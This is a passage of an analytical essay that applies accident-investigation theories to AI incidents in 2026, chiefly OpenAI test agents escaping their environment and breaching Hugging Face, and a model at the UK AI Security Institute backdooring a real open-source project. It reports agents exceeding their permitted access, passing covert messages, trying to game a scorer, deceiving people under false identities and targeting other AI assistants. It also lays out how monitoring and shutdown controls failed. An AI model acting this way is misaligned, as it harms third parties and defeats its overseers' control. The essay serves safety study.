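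The claim that OpenAI deliberately designed the April update to flatter users fits poorly with the company's own rules against sycophancy, its testers' objections and its quick withdrawal of the update. But a lack of intent does not excuse OpenAI. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A company that rewards its model for users' approval and counts returning users can end up with a flattering product even if nobody there wants one. In June 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that 42 states had demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged. Those records could show whether managers knew in April 2025 that people were returning to the new version because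 it flattered them.

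## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A year earlier, OpenAI's testers had voiced doubts about the flattering ChatGPT update, but the company released it anyway. This time, staff noticed warning signs three times in about six weeks, and the work either continued or soon restarted. A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

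OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. It ran the evaluation with some safeguards off to find out the most a model could do. One of the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale with stronger safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Warnings and decisions

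Most of the public evidence about the response comes from two documents of 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they allow a timeline of who knew what:

| Date | What happened | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some reach the internet against the rules | A team inside OpenAI sees examples of both | The leaders who later handle the July outage |
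| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders trace this to ExploitGym and to the messages, and advise that the run need not stop | The same leaders |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks out the shared service, and responders find signs of a takeover | Responders and their leaders know about the takeover | The leaders do not know about the messages or what they mean |
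| 7 July | Cyber tests restart after repairs | Staff know which weaknesses they have closed | Nobody has established whether the agents will look for others |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Only the agents know who is behind it | OpenAI's staff |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are safe | Both companies know of an attack | Neither has identified the attacker |
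| 19 July | An alert reports odd use of credentials, and responders start stopping the tests five and a half hours later | Responders know that a test has gone wrong | Nobody connects it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and call the company, which recognises two of them | Both companies | The public, until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July |

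The eight days between 27 June and 5 July are the most revealing. The on-call responders had already traced the agents' activity to the messages, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know that the messages existed. Between them, people at OpenAI knew every important fact, but nobody who could act on all the facts knew them all. Vaughan described the same kind of problem at NASA and called it structural secrecy.

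The delay after late May also affected the agents. The research model was in training while its agents could use the unauthorised channel. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs that produced the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Staff erased the messages when they rebuilt the shared service in July, but this did not undo what the model had learned. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests restarted.

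OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on the early warnings. The technical report says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says "should have". "Should" is a much stronger claim because it implies that people had enough information at the time, whereas "could" describes a possibility that became visible afterwards. An investigator would have to support "should" with what each person saw at the time.

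### "Rogue AI" and "human failure"

Early accounts of the intrusion blamed either the models or people. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Sherman (2026) wrote in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that two models "had gone rogue". Nate Soares, who heads a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called the break-in "GPT's first felony". OODA Loop's *What Happened* instead pointed readers to a critique of OpenAI's "irresponsible decisions, and ignorance", and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* said that the company "knew in late May".

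The conditions in which the model ran clearly mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. Chapanis used the same approach when he compared the B-17 with the C-47. OpenAI's experiments were preliminary, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The phrase "rogue AI" is partly fair, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on. But it also suggests that the model's character explains the attack, and OpenAI's results count against that.

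The tasks mattered too. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 were 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed in their messages. An account that blames only a rogue model leaves out the people who set the tasks, turned off the safeguards and chose what training would reward.

"Human failure" has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't identify which human failed. The people who saw odd behaviour in May, the responders who advised against stopping the run in June and whoever approved the restart in July all had different information, so saying that OpenAI "knew" treats them as one person who had all of it. If the company dismissed the responder who gave the advice of 27 June, the next person on call would have the same alerts and rules, like the replacement for the nurse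 in the invented hospital.

By August OpenAI was explaining the intrusion more broadly, as a systemic failure of both alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. This explanation fits the evidence better. But calling the failure systemic can also end the inquiry, unless someone works out which parts of the system failed to inform or restrain which others.

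### Was it a normal accident?

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, draws on Charles Perrow's argument that complex technology will produce accidents even under flawless management. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a graduate student's program that escaped his control in 1988 and reached some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. That accident led to the first computer emergency response team. On this view, an accident that does little damage is almost welcome, because it exposes weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

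Perrow's account of unexpected interactions fits this case well. Agents working on separate tasks pooled their discoveries through a service that staff had installed for another purpose, which no designer had planned for. His other condition, tight coupling, fits badly. The crew at Three Mile Island had minutes to act, whereas OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in and could have stopped the tests at any moment without endangering anyone.

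The interaction had also been foreseen by then. Staff had seen the messages and the forbidden internet access in May, and responders had traced the messages again in June. As with the warning from Davis-Besse, people had already seen a milder version of the accident. Because these warnings were handled far from flawlessly, the case cannot show that flawless management would have failed.

OpenAI told Hugging Face who had attacked it on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary also gets this wrong, stating that Hugging Face found out weeks later from a conference talk, but it is right that the victim depended on the developer to come forward. Its call for standing teams to handle such incidents doesn't need Perrow's theory. The call comes with a useful caution, since the emergency team of 1988 began with four part-time workers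 and a wider network took until about 2005 to develop.

### Safety as control: STAMP and CAST

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who criticised Safety-II, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which deals with the connections between people, organisations and machines. It treats safety as a problem of control. A safety constraint is a limit that the system must not cross, and an accident happens when those responsible for a constraint fail to enforce it. This can happen without any part breaking. In Tempe, for example, Uber's braking delay worked as its engineers had programmed it.

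The control structure consists of the people, organisations and machines that enforce the constraints. Each level gives instructions or sets limits for the one below, and needs feedback from it to know whether the instructions and limits are working. Anyone or anything that controls a process acts on a process model, a picture of the process's current state. At Three Mile Island, the operators believed the reactor was full of water, and they lacked the feedback to correct that process model.

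Leveson lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller may fail to act when action is needed, take an action that causes danger, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. OpenAI's staff did not stop the run on 27 June. They ended the July halt after about two days, which was too soon. They stopped the tests on 19 July, but that was eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face.

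Leveson's method for investigating accidents with this model is Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). The investigator identifies the loss and the constraints, draws the control structure, examines the part each controller played, looks for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, and recommends changes. Rasmussen's AcciMap mainly traces influence towards the accident, while CAST also traces information back from the work to the people in charge of it, so it suits a case in which warnings failed to reach the right people.

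The loss here was unauthorised access to another company's systems. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of program code. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports, they were able to read 956 stored secrets. Two constraints follow from this:

- A model under test must not act on any system outside its test environment.
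- If it does, staff must detect this and stop it before it harms anyone.

An investigator who considered only the first would list security flaws but leave out the warnings of May, June and July, which concern the second.

### The control structure at OpenAI

The control structure runs from the agents up to bodies outside the company. CAST asks of each level what it was responsible for, what it knew, and why its conduct made sense to it:

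| Level | Responsibility | Information before 19 July | Probable reason for its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Solve the task within the test environment | The task, their tools and other agents' messages | Training had rewarded shortcuts, and they had no good way to give up |
| Test team | Choose the tasks, limits and safeguards | Test results, but no automatic alerts from the agents' reasoning | Safeguards hide what a model can do, and the environment seemed sealed |
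| On-call responders | Investigate alerts and limit damage | Agents were scanning the network and exchanging messages | The test asks for attacks, so a scan could look like normal work |
| Security leaders | Decide how to handle an incident and when it is over | A takeover of one shared service | Staff had closed the routes they knew about |
| Executives | Decide what to monitor and when to pause work | OpenAI mentions reports to them only after 19 July | Monitoring is expensive, so it went to the work they considered riskiest |
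| Outside bodies | Protect their own systems, or hold OpenAI to account | Nothing that connected OpenAI's tests with an attack | A customer's test was an unlikely suspect |

Much of the last column is inference. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the technical report includes almost none of the employees' reasoning, and a CAST investigator would make the same objection. The outside reviewers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), did not supply it either, because their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examined how the agents behaved rather than how the staff responded.

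The advice of 27 June most needs explaining. Because ExploitGym is a test of breaking into systems, and the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research network, the responders might reasonably have thought they were watching an unusually energetic attempt at the task. An investigator should ask them how many such alerts they had handled that month, how many had turned out to matter, and whether they felt entitled to stop an expensive run belonging to another team. If similar alerts had come in every week and always proved harmless, the advice followed local practice, much as drift had made flying with damaged O-rings seem normal. If this was the first such alert, the advice is much harder to understand.

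Their leaders saw the situation differently on 5 July, as a compromised piece of software, and responded as good security staff do. They took the service offline, preserved its storage for study, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service, and told the supplier about the flaw. These steps would have been adequate against an intruder who depended on that flaw, but repairing one service could not stop the model from looking for ways round its limits. If the leaders had known the facts from May and June, they might have recognised a fault in the model's behaviour and called in the people who train it.

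OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety incident and security incident. That helps to explain why the May team's observation led to no action. Staff responsible for model behaviour may see an agent's forbidden internet access as a training problem, while security staff may see it as a network flaw, so each group can expect the other to deal with it.

Executives had set a rule for stopping work, but it depended on measurements of what models could do. In its published Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" of a model that reached a "Critical" level of risk until it had defined suitable safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the definition of "Critical" includes carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target with only a general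 goal and no human guidance. The July agents arguably did this. But the rule can only work if somebody tells the executives what the agents are doing, and the agents did harm during the tests meant to measure a dangerous ability.

OpenAI also had to choose where to use monitoring, because it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it covers. Its monitoring programs check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated these programs on internal use of its best models and on major training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. It did not run them on these evaluations. The choice rested on a weak assumption, that a test in a sealed environment was less risky. These tests combined a strong model, a task that required attacks, and fewer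 safeguards than any customer's version had.

Even the agents acted on a mistaken process model. According to the outside reviewers' findings, reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had worked out early how to produce the answers without solving the tasks as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. But the scorer OpenAI used did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

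### The missing feedback

Staff who saw odd behaviour had no dependable way to alert the leaders who could stop the work. This is the largest gap, and it appeared twice, after late May and after 27 June. The second occasion is more worrying because it happened within incident response. A shared record of every incident involving the same service or evaluation would have shown the June finding to the people who handled the July outage.

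As far as OpenAI's account shows, staff ran no test as part of the July restart. They repaired the known weaknesses, but those repairs could not show whether the agents would look for others. To find out, staff could have restarted a few tasks under close watch and read what the agents wrote. The logs already contained a hint, because on 6 July, after the rebuild, the service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. The rejections showed that a barrier was working, but also that something was still trying to get past it.

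The agents had no useful way to report that a task was impossible. Only a high score counted as success, so they had no natural point at which to stop, and OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the others. An option to declare a task broken would also have helped the test team find problems with its test.

Information also failed to pass between the two companies. They were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking about its own data. Three days later Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. An investigator would want to know whether Hugging Face's staff had already noticed the name by 17 July and, if so, what kept them from mentioning it. One plausible explanation is that they did not suspect OpenAI because it had approached them as a customer worried about its data.

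OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is believable but makes the new system look better than it should, because the company had tuned its monitors in hindsight to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred. An alert also might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had one two weeks earlier, and the people who read it investigated it competently and let the tests continue.

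### Recommendations and announced remedies

Each gap suggests a change, and OpenAI has announced something that corresponds to most of them:

| Recommendation from the analysis | What OpenAI announced | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Send every report of an agent crossing a boundary to one office that covers both security and model behaviour | Clearer rules on when to escalate and which teams must respond | Staff recognising behaviour that no rule describes |
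| Stop a suspicious run unless someone can show that it is safe | For the most severe alerts, a pause if responders cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | How the system ranks the alert |
| Restart only after a trial shows that the behaviour has gone | Rules on who may approve a restart | What evidence that person must see |
| Monitor tests without safeguards at least as closely as other work | Monitoring of all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Paying the extra computing cost |
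| Give agents a way to report an impossible task | Training that rewards them for stopping safely or asking for clarification | Graders that can tell an impossible task from a hard one |
| Set up a direct line to companies that a test might affect | A section on incident response and disclosure in the November rules | Outsiders learning early enough to act |

The 30-minute rule is the best of these because it changes what happens when people are unsure. It reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, so whoever wants a suspicious run to continue has to show that the alarm is false.

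The rule will be hard to keep, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose OpenAI monitors 100,000 runs a month, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 will produce about 109 alerts, or between three and four a day. A responder who dismissed every alert would be right about eleven times out of twelve. That person would learn to stop worrying, and managers would have good reason to raise the threshold for a severe alert. An investigator can check whether the rule still works by counting how often responders pause a run that turns out to be harmless. If they never do, they are probably demanding proof of danger again.

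OpenAI had more than one reason for the changes. It told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A forthcoming model, Astra, had separately shown signs of reaching the Critical level. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Measures chosen for a more capable model may not address why staff let a test continue in June.

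Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency", the release of details for others to study, and $100 million worth of computing power for building defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI. Legal demands may reveal the employees' reasoning, which the published reports lack, but people who expect their words to appear in court tend to write and say less.

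In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. The six incidents could be a sign that safety was getting worse, or equally that reporting had begun to work, because an organisation that makes reporting easier will hear of more incidents even if they happen no more often.

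### The September pause and the November rules

On 20 September, soon after the new controls were in place, an agent in a training run again got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Monitoring flagged it in 15 minutes, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also describes a failed kill switch.

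In Leveson's terms, feedback had improved since July, with people or programs noticing the problem within minutes instead of weeks, but the control action was still too slow. If responders received a top-priority alert, the August rule gave them half an hour to rule out a false alarm or pause the run, yet the model continued for about five times that long. An investigator should establish whether an alert reached anyone, whether that person assumed that the automatic system had already acted, and whether a manual stop was available. People who trust an automatic shutdown can become less vigilant, as happened with the driving system in Tempe.

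In a statement about the incident, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. Writing the assumption down was progress, because in July OpenAI had made decisions about monitoring on the belief that the test environment was sealed, and no one had been required to defend that belief. But someone still needs to check an assumption after it is written down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

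This time OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would wait until it had confirmed the repair and had people attack the system to look for other gaps. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after 11 days. The July halt had lasted about two days and ended once staff had closed the known weaknesses, without a search for unknown ones. The September pause is therefore better evidence of learning than any of the announcements. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of this kind of training.

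On 18 November OpenAI set out its rules for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the main technical measures. Training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

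These measures closely address what went wrong in September. Cutting the connection is also the kind of remedy Leveson prefers, since it removes a hazard instead of relying on people to notice it in time. The 35-second stop would have made little difference on 27 June, because the responders decided no stop was necessary. In a similar case, the rule about doubtful alerts would be the useful protection, but only if the monitoring system rated a strange but apparently harmless scan of the company's own network as severe enough to wake someone.

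## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government organisation that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. On the morning of 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AISI staff received an alert that data was leaving one of their test machines through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. When they read through the AI agent's work, they found that it had been trying to get malicious code into a real software project.

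The agents worked on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where they had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, seven models attempted the challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to invited customers, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

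An investigator would normally list what went wrong in the 10 runs and recommend a remedy for each problem. On the resilience view, the investigator should also study the 112 runs in which agents stayed within the exercise, and the people who kept the other 10 from doing damage.

### What the agents did

The worst episode lasted about 34 hours. Mythos 5 searched the public internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name matched a keyword. It wrongly concluded that altering this software would help solve the challenge. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the project's developers had no connection with AISI.

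The agent submitted a genuine fix to the project with malicious code hidden inside. When a bystander objected in public, the agent denied the charge, edited its earlier work to look harmless, and used a second invented identity to vouch for the first. It also sent messages to real people under false names and planted instructions meant to mislead other people's AI coding assistants.

AISI does not know how far the agent understood that these people were real. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in later replays the agent often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated.

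### Which conditions differed between runs

AISI named several factors that contributed to the incident. For each one, the other runs could show something that the bad runs cannot:

| Factor named by AISI | Did it differ between runs? | What the other runs could show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kept looking for a way through a hard task | Probably | What agents did when they were stuck but stayed in the exercise |
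| Faulty instructions led some agents to think the task had no permitted solution | Yes | How many well-behaved agents had the same instructions |
| Agents had open internet access | No | What agents normally used it for |
| AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran | No | How often such monitoring would have raised a false alarm |
| Nobody had told agents what they must not do online | Apparently not | Whether agents held back without being told |
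| Staff had not revisited a risk judgement made for weaker models | No | How weaker models had behaved in the same position |

AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking.

Conditions that were the same in every run cannot explain why 10 runs went wrong and 112 did not. To find out why a particular agent left the exercise, an investigator has to look at what differed between runs. The shared conditions still matter for prevention, since an agent without internet access could not have contacted anyone.

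The comparison also bears on a disagreement about blame. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In *AI agents went rogue again*, she worries that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Those decisions were important, but AISI asked for hacking in all 122 runs, and the agents kept to the simulated network in 112 of them. The request alone therefore does not explain why one agent spent more than a day deceiving strangers.

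### An old judgement about risk

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough. In Rasmussen's terms, the accident boundary moved towards an unchanged practice, because each new model could do more with the same access.

Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That is easier to say in hindsight, but AISI did have a warning. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and the problems at AISI began on 25 July. AISI's test included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in that intrusion.

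Four days is a short time for an institution to review its methods. Staff may also have thought the OpenAI case did not apply to them, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, whereas AISI had deliberately opened its own. An investigator should find out whether anyone at AISI discussed OpenAI's announcement in connection with the cyber ranges, and what they concluded.

AISI says it uses fine-grained limits on network access in all its other evaluations, so a safer practice already existed inside the institute. It gave agents on the cyber ranges wider access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Before writing new rules, an investigator could ask the other teams how they keep their tests realistic despite the limits. Someone working only from a list of failures could easily miss this question.

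### Rates by model

Ninety-two per cent of the runs stayed within the exercise, but this average conceals a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the exercise | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

None of the other five models left the exercise, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because each had only about nine runs. A model as likely to leave as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12 per cent chance of not doing so in nine runs.

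The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seems less likely to be due to chance. The models left the exercise in ten of their 78 combined runs. If both were equally likely to do so and the runs were independent, the chance that at least nine of those ten would be Mythos 5's is about 1 in 58.

However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, GPT-5.6 Sol probably came across such leftovers. If so, the model's one bad run might not have happened had AISI tested it alone.

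The same could be true of some Mythos 5 runs. Suppose only three of the nine went wrong without outside influence, and the other six followed what earlier agents had left. Mythos 5 would then have three independent cases and GPT-5.6 Sol none. If the models were equally likely to leave the exercise, all three cases would come from Mythos 5 about one time in six, so chance could explain the difference. The models may also have faced different conditions, as The Hacker News points out. If Mythos 5 got the faulty instructions more often, for example, AISI would have caused some of the difference.

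### Nineteen actions, fewer events

The 19 actions are even less independent than the runs. Once the agent had decided to get its code into the project, it used the false identity, the messages to maintainers and the denials to carry out that one decision. If its search had not found a project with a matching name, the series might never have started. The number of actions partly measures how long an agent persisted, so it is a poor guide to how often agents leave the exercise.

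AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, with a handful of related actions elsewhere. But no single run can have produced most of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine runs. Each of those runs had at least one action, so none had more than nine. Either the line of activity continued through several runs, or the actions were more spread out than AISI's summary suggests. Keeping runs apart would have prevented many of the actions if later agents were continuing an earlier one's work, but would have done much less if several agents started on their own.

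### Comparing ordinary runs with bad ones

To judge how much the faulty instructions mattered, an investigator also needs to examine the ordinary runs. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits, but it also found agents going outside the exercise when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

Suppose seven of the ten bad runs had the faulty instructions. That sounds like strong evidence against the instructions, but its strength depends on how common they were in the other 112 runs. These invented figures show two possibilities:

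| Ordinary runs with faulty instructions | Bad runs among all runs with faulty instructions | Bad runs among all runs with sound instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 78 of 112 | 7 of 85 (8%) | 3 of 37 (8%) |
| 14 of 112 | 7 of 21 (33%) | 3 of 101 (3%) |

The faulty instructions made no difference in the top row, but made a bad run about eleven times as likely in the bottom row. An investigator who read only the ten bad runs could not tell the two situations apart, which is the same problem Thiokol's engineers had with the O-rings.

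The 34 ordinary runs of Mythos 5 are probably the most useful for comparison, because that model caused most of the trouble. Reviewers could check whether these agents got stuck for as long, whether they found the same software project, and what they did next. One agent may have found a real person's project and left it alone because it belonged to a stranger, while another may have solved the task before it needed to search the internet. Both runs would count as successes, although only the first agent would have shown restraint.

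Risky Bulletin reports that Mythos 5 sometimes pulled back from more extensive hacking. If those cases shared a feature, such as a clear sign that a website belonged to a real company, AISI could include it in later tests and check whether it reliably makes the model pull back.

AISI has transcripts and a tool that would suit this work. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it has searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour that it had missed. It has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps reviewers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Finding more failures was the urgent task, but reviewers could also search the same transcripts for agents that had an opportunity to go too far and did not take it.

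### What kept the harm from spreading

Four things limited the damage, and they differ greatly in how far anyone could rely on them again.

The security alert was partly luck. Staff noticed the traffic because the agent had used Tor. The agents had permission to use the internet, so a visit to an ordinary website would not have looked suspicious, and the institute's general monitoring might have missed the traffic if the agent had kept to its normal connection.

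The response after the alert was much more dependable. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. OpenAI's responders had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping theirs. AISI can practise its response and decide who has authority to order a shutdown, so it has good reason to expect similar speed next time. But the harmful activity had begun about three days before the alert. In terms of Hollnagel's four potentials, AISI was much better at responding than at monitoring.

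The software project's maintainer refused the code after the bystander warned that it was malicious. Both probably recognised the attack before anyone at AISI did, because the agent had time to deny the warning, revise its code and bring in its second identity before staff stopped it. The warning was public, but AISI apparently did not learn of it at the time.

AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance". Careful review is a good defence for one project, but a weaker one when agents can keep trying. Suppose maintainers catch malicious code 95 times out of 100. If agents make 50 separate attempts on different projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent. Many small projects also depend on one or two unpaid maintainers, who may accept code that nobody else has looked at.

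Someone who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, the agent briefly had access to that environment. If the person had used an everyday computer, the agent might have reached real files, and AISI could not have reported that nobody came to harm. The institute had no control over whether the person took this precaution.

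AISI had arranged only two of the protections around the test, the alert and the shutdown. The rest came from members of the public who had not agreed to take part and who spent their own time dealing with a government test. An investigator who looked only at outcomes might miss this and conclude that the test's safeguards had worked. It is fair to praise the public's vigilance, but a plan for the next test should not depend on it.

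### Clean records and luck

AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations that week. It had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Later that month, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

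Leveson would probably approve of these remedies. The resilience view also supports them, because studying what went right shows how much depended on strangers. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter about the missing monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American.

AISI could also try out each new model in a few closely watched runs before starting a large test. If Mythos 5 leaves the exercise in 21 per cent of runs, ten trial runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If only three of the nine bad runs went wrong on their own, the chance falls to about 50 per cent. Trial runs would still be far better than relying on a judgement made for weaker models.

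But the 112 clean runs in this test do not prove a model safe, because some of the agents may never have come across a real project that seemed relevant.

The record on escapes has the same weakness. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates agents from the institute's other systems. But these agents already had internet access, which OpenAI's agents had to break out to get. Now that AISI has restricted access, an agent has more reason to try to break out, so the good record from July is weak evidence about whether it will.

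## Whether theories of human error apply to an AI agent

An investigator can treat an AI agent as an operator, like the nurse in the invented hospital, or as a component, like the relief valve at Three Mile Island. An agent resembles an operator because it works at the sharp end, interprets what it finds and chooses its next step. It is also like a component, since a company made it and can copy it or replace it with a new version. The investigator tries to reconstruct how the situation looked to an operator at the time, but asks who designed a valve and how they tested it.

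### The framework of Ezell and colleagues

Ezell and colleagues treat the agent much like an operator. They draw on human-factors methods such as HFACS, the checklist for flight accidents, and sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the software linking the model to its tools | Training rewards answers that users like, so the model learns to flatter | Documentation of the system, and access to it for experiments |
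| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A shop's support agent can't reach a customer's order history and gives generic advice | Activity logs, and information about the tools |
| Cognitive errors | Flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | An agent misunderstands a request | Activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning |

Cognitive errors come closest to the harm, but in this framework they arise from the other two groups, which applies the organisational view to a machine. The groups can overlap. For example, a badly chosen reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues therefore advise analysts to use whichever category helps them find a remedy.

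Investigators need detailed records as much as they need categories of error. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers, and the companies that deploy agents, to keep these records and give them to investigators on request. An investigator who has only the harmful output can conclude that the agent misunderstood its task, but that conclusion, like "human error", explains little about why the failure happened.

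### The objection that a model is only a component

Kroll and colleagues think most work on AI safety wrongly starts with the model, when safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and technology. They regard alignment training, benchmarks and model audits as work on one component, which is necessary but cannot show that the system is safe. One of their examples is Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX-8 had already been proven in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

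On this argument, an inquiry that concludes only that "the model was misaligned" makes the same mistake Heinrich made when he blamed workers, because it overlooks the role of whoever connected the model to the internet.

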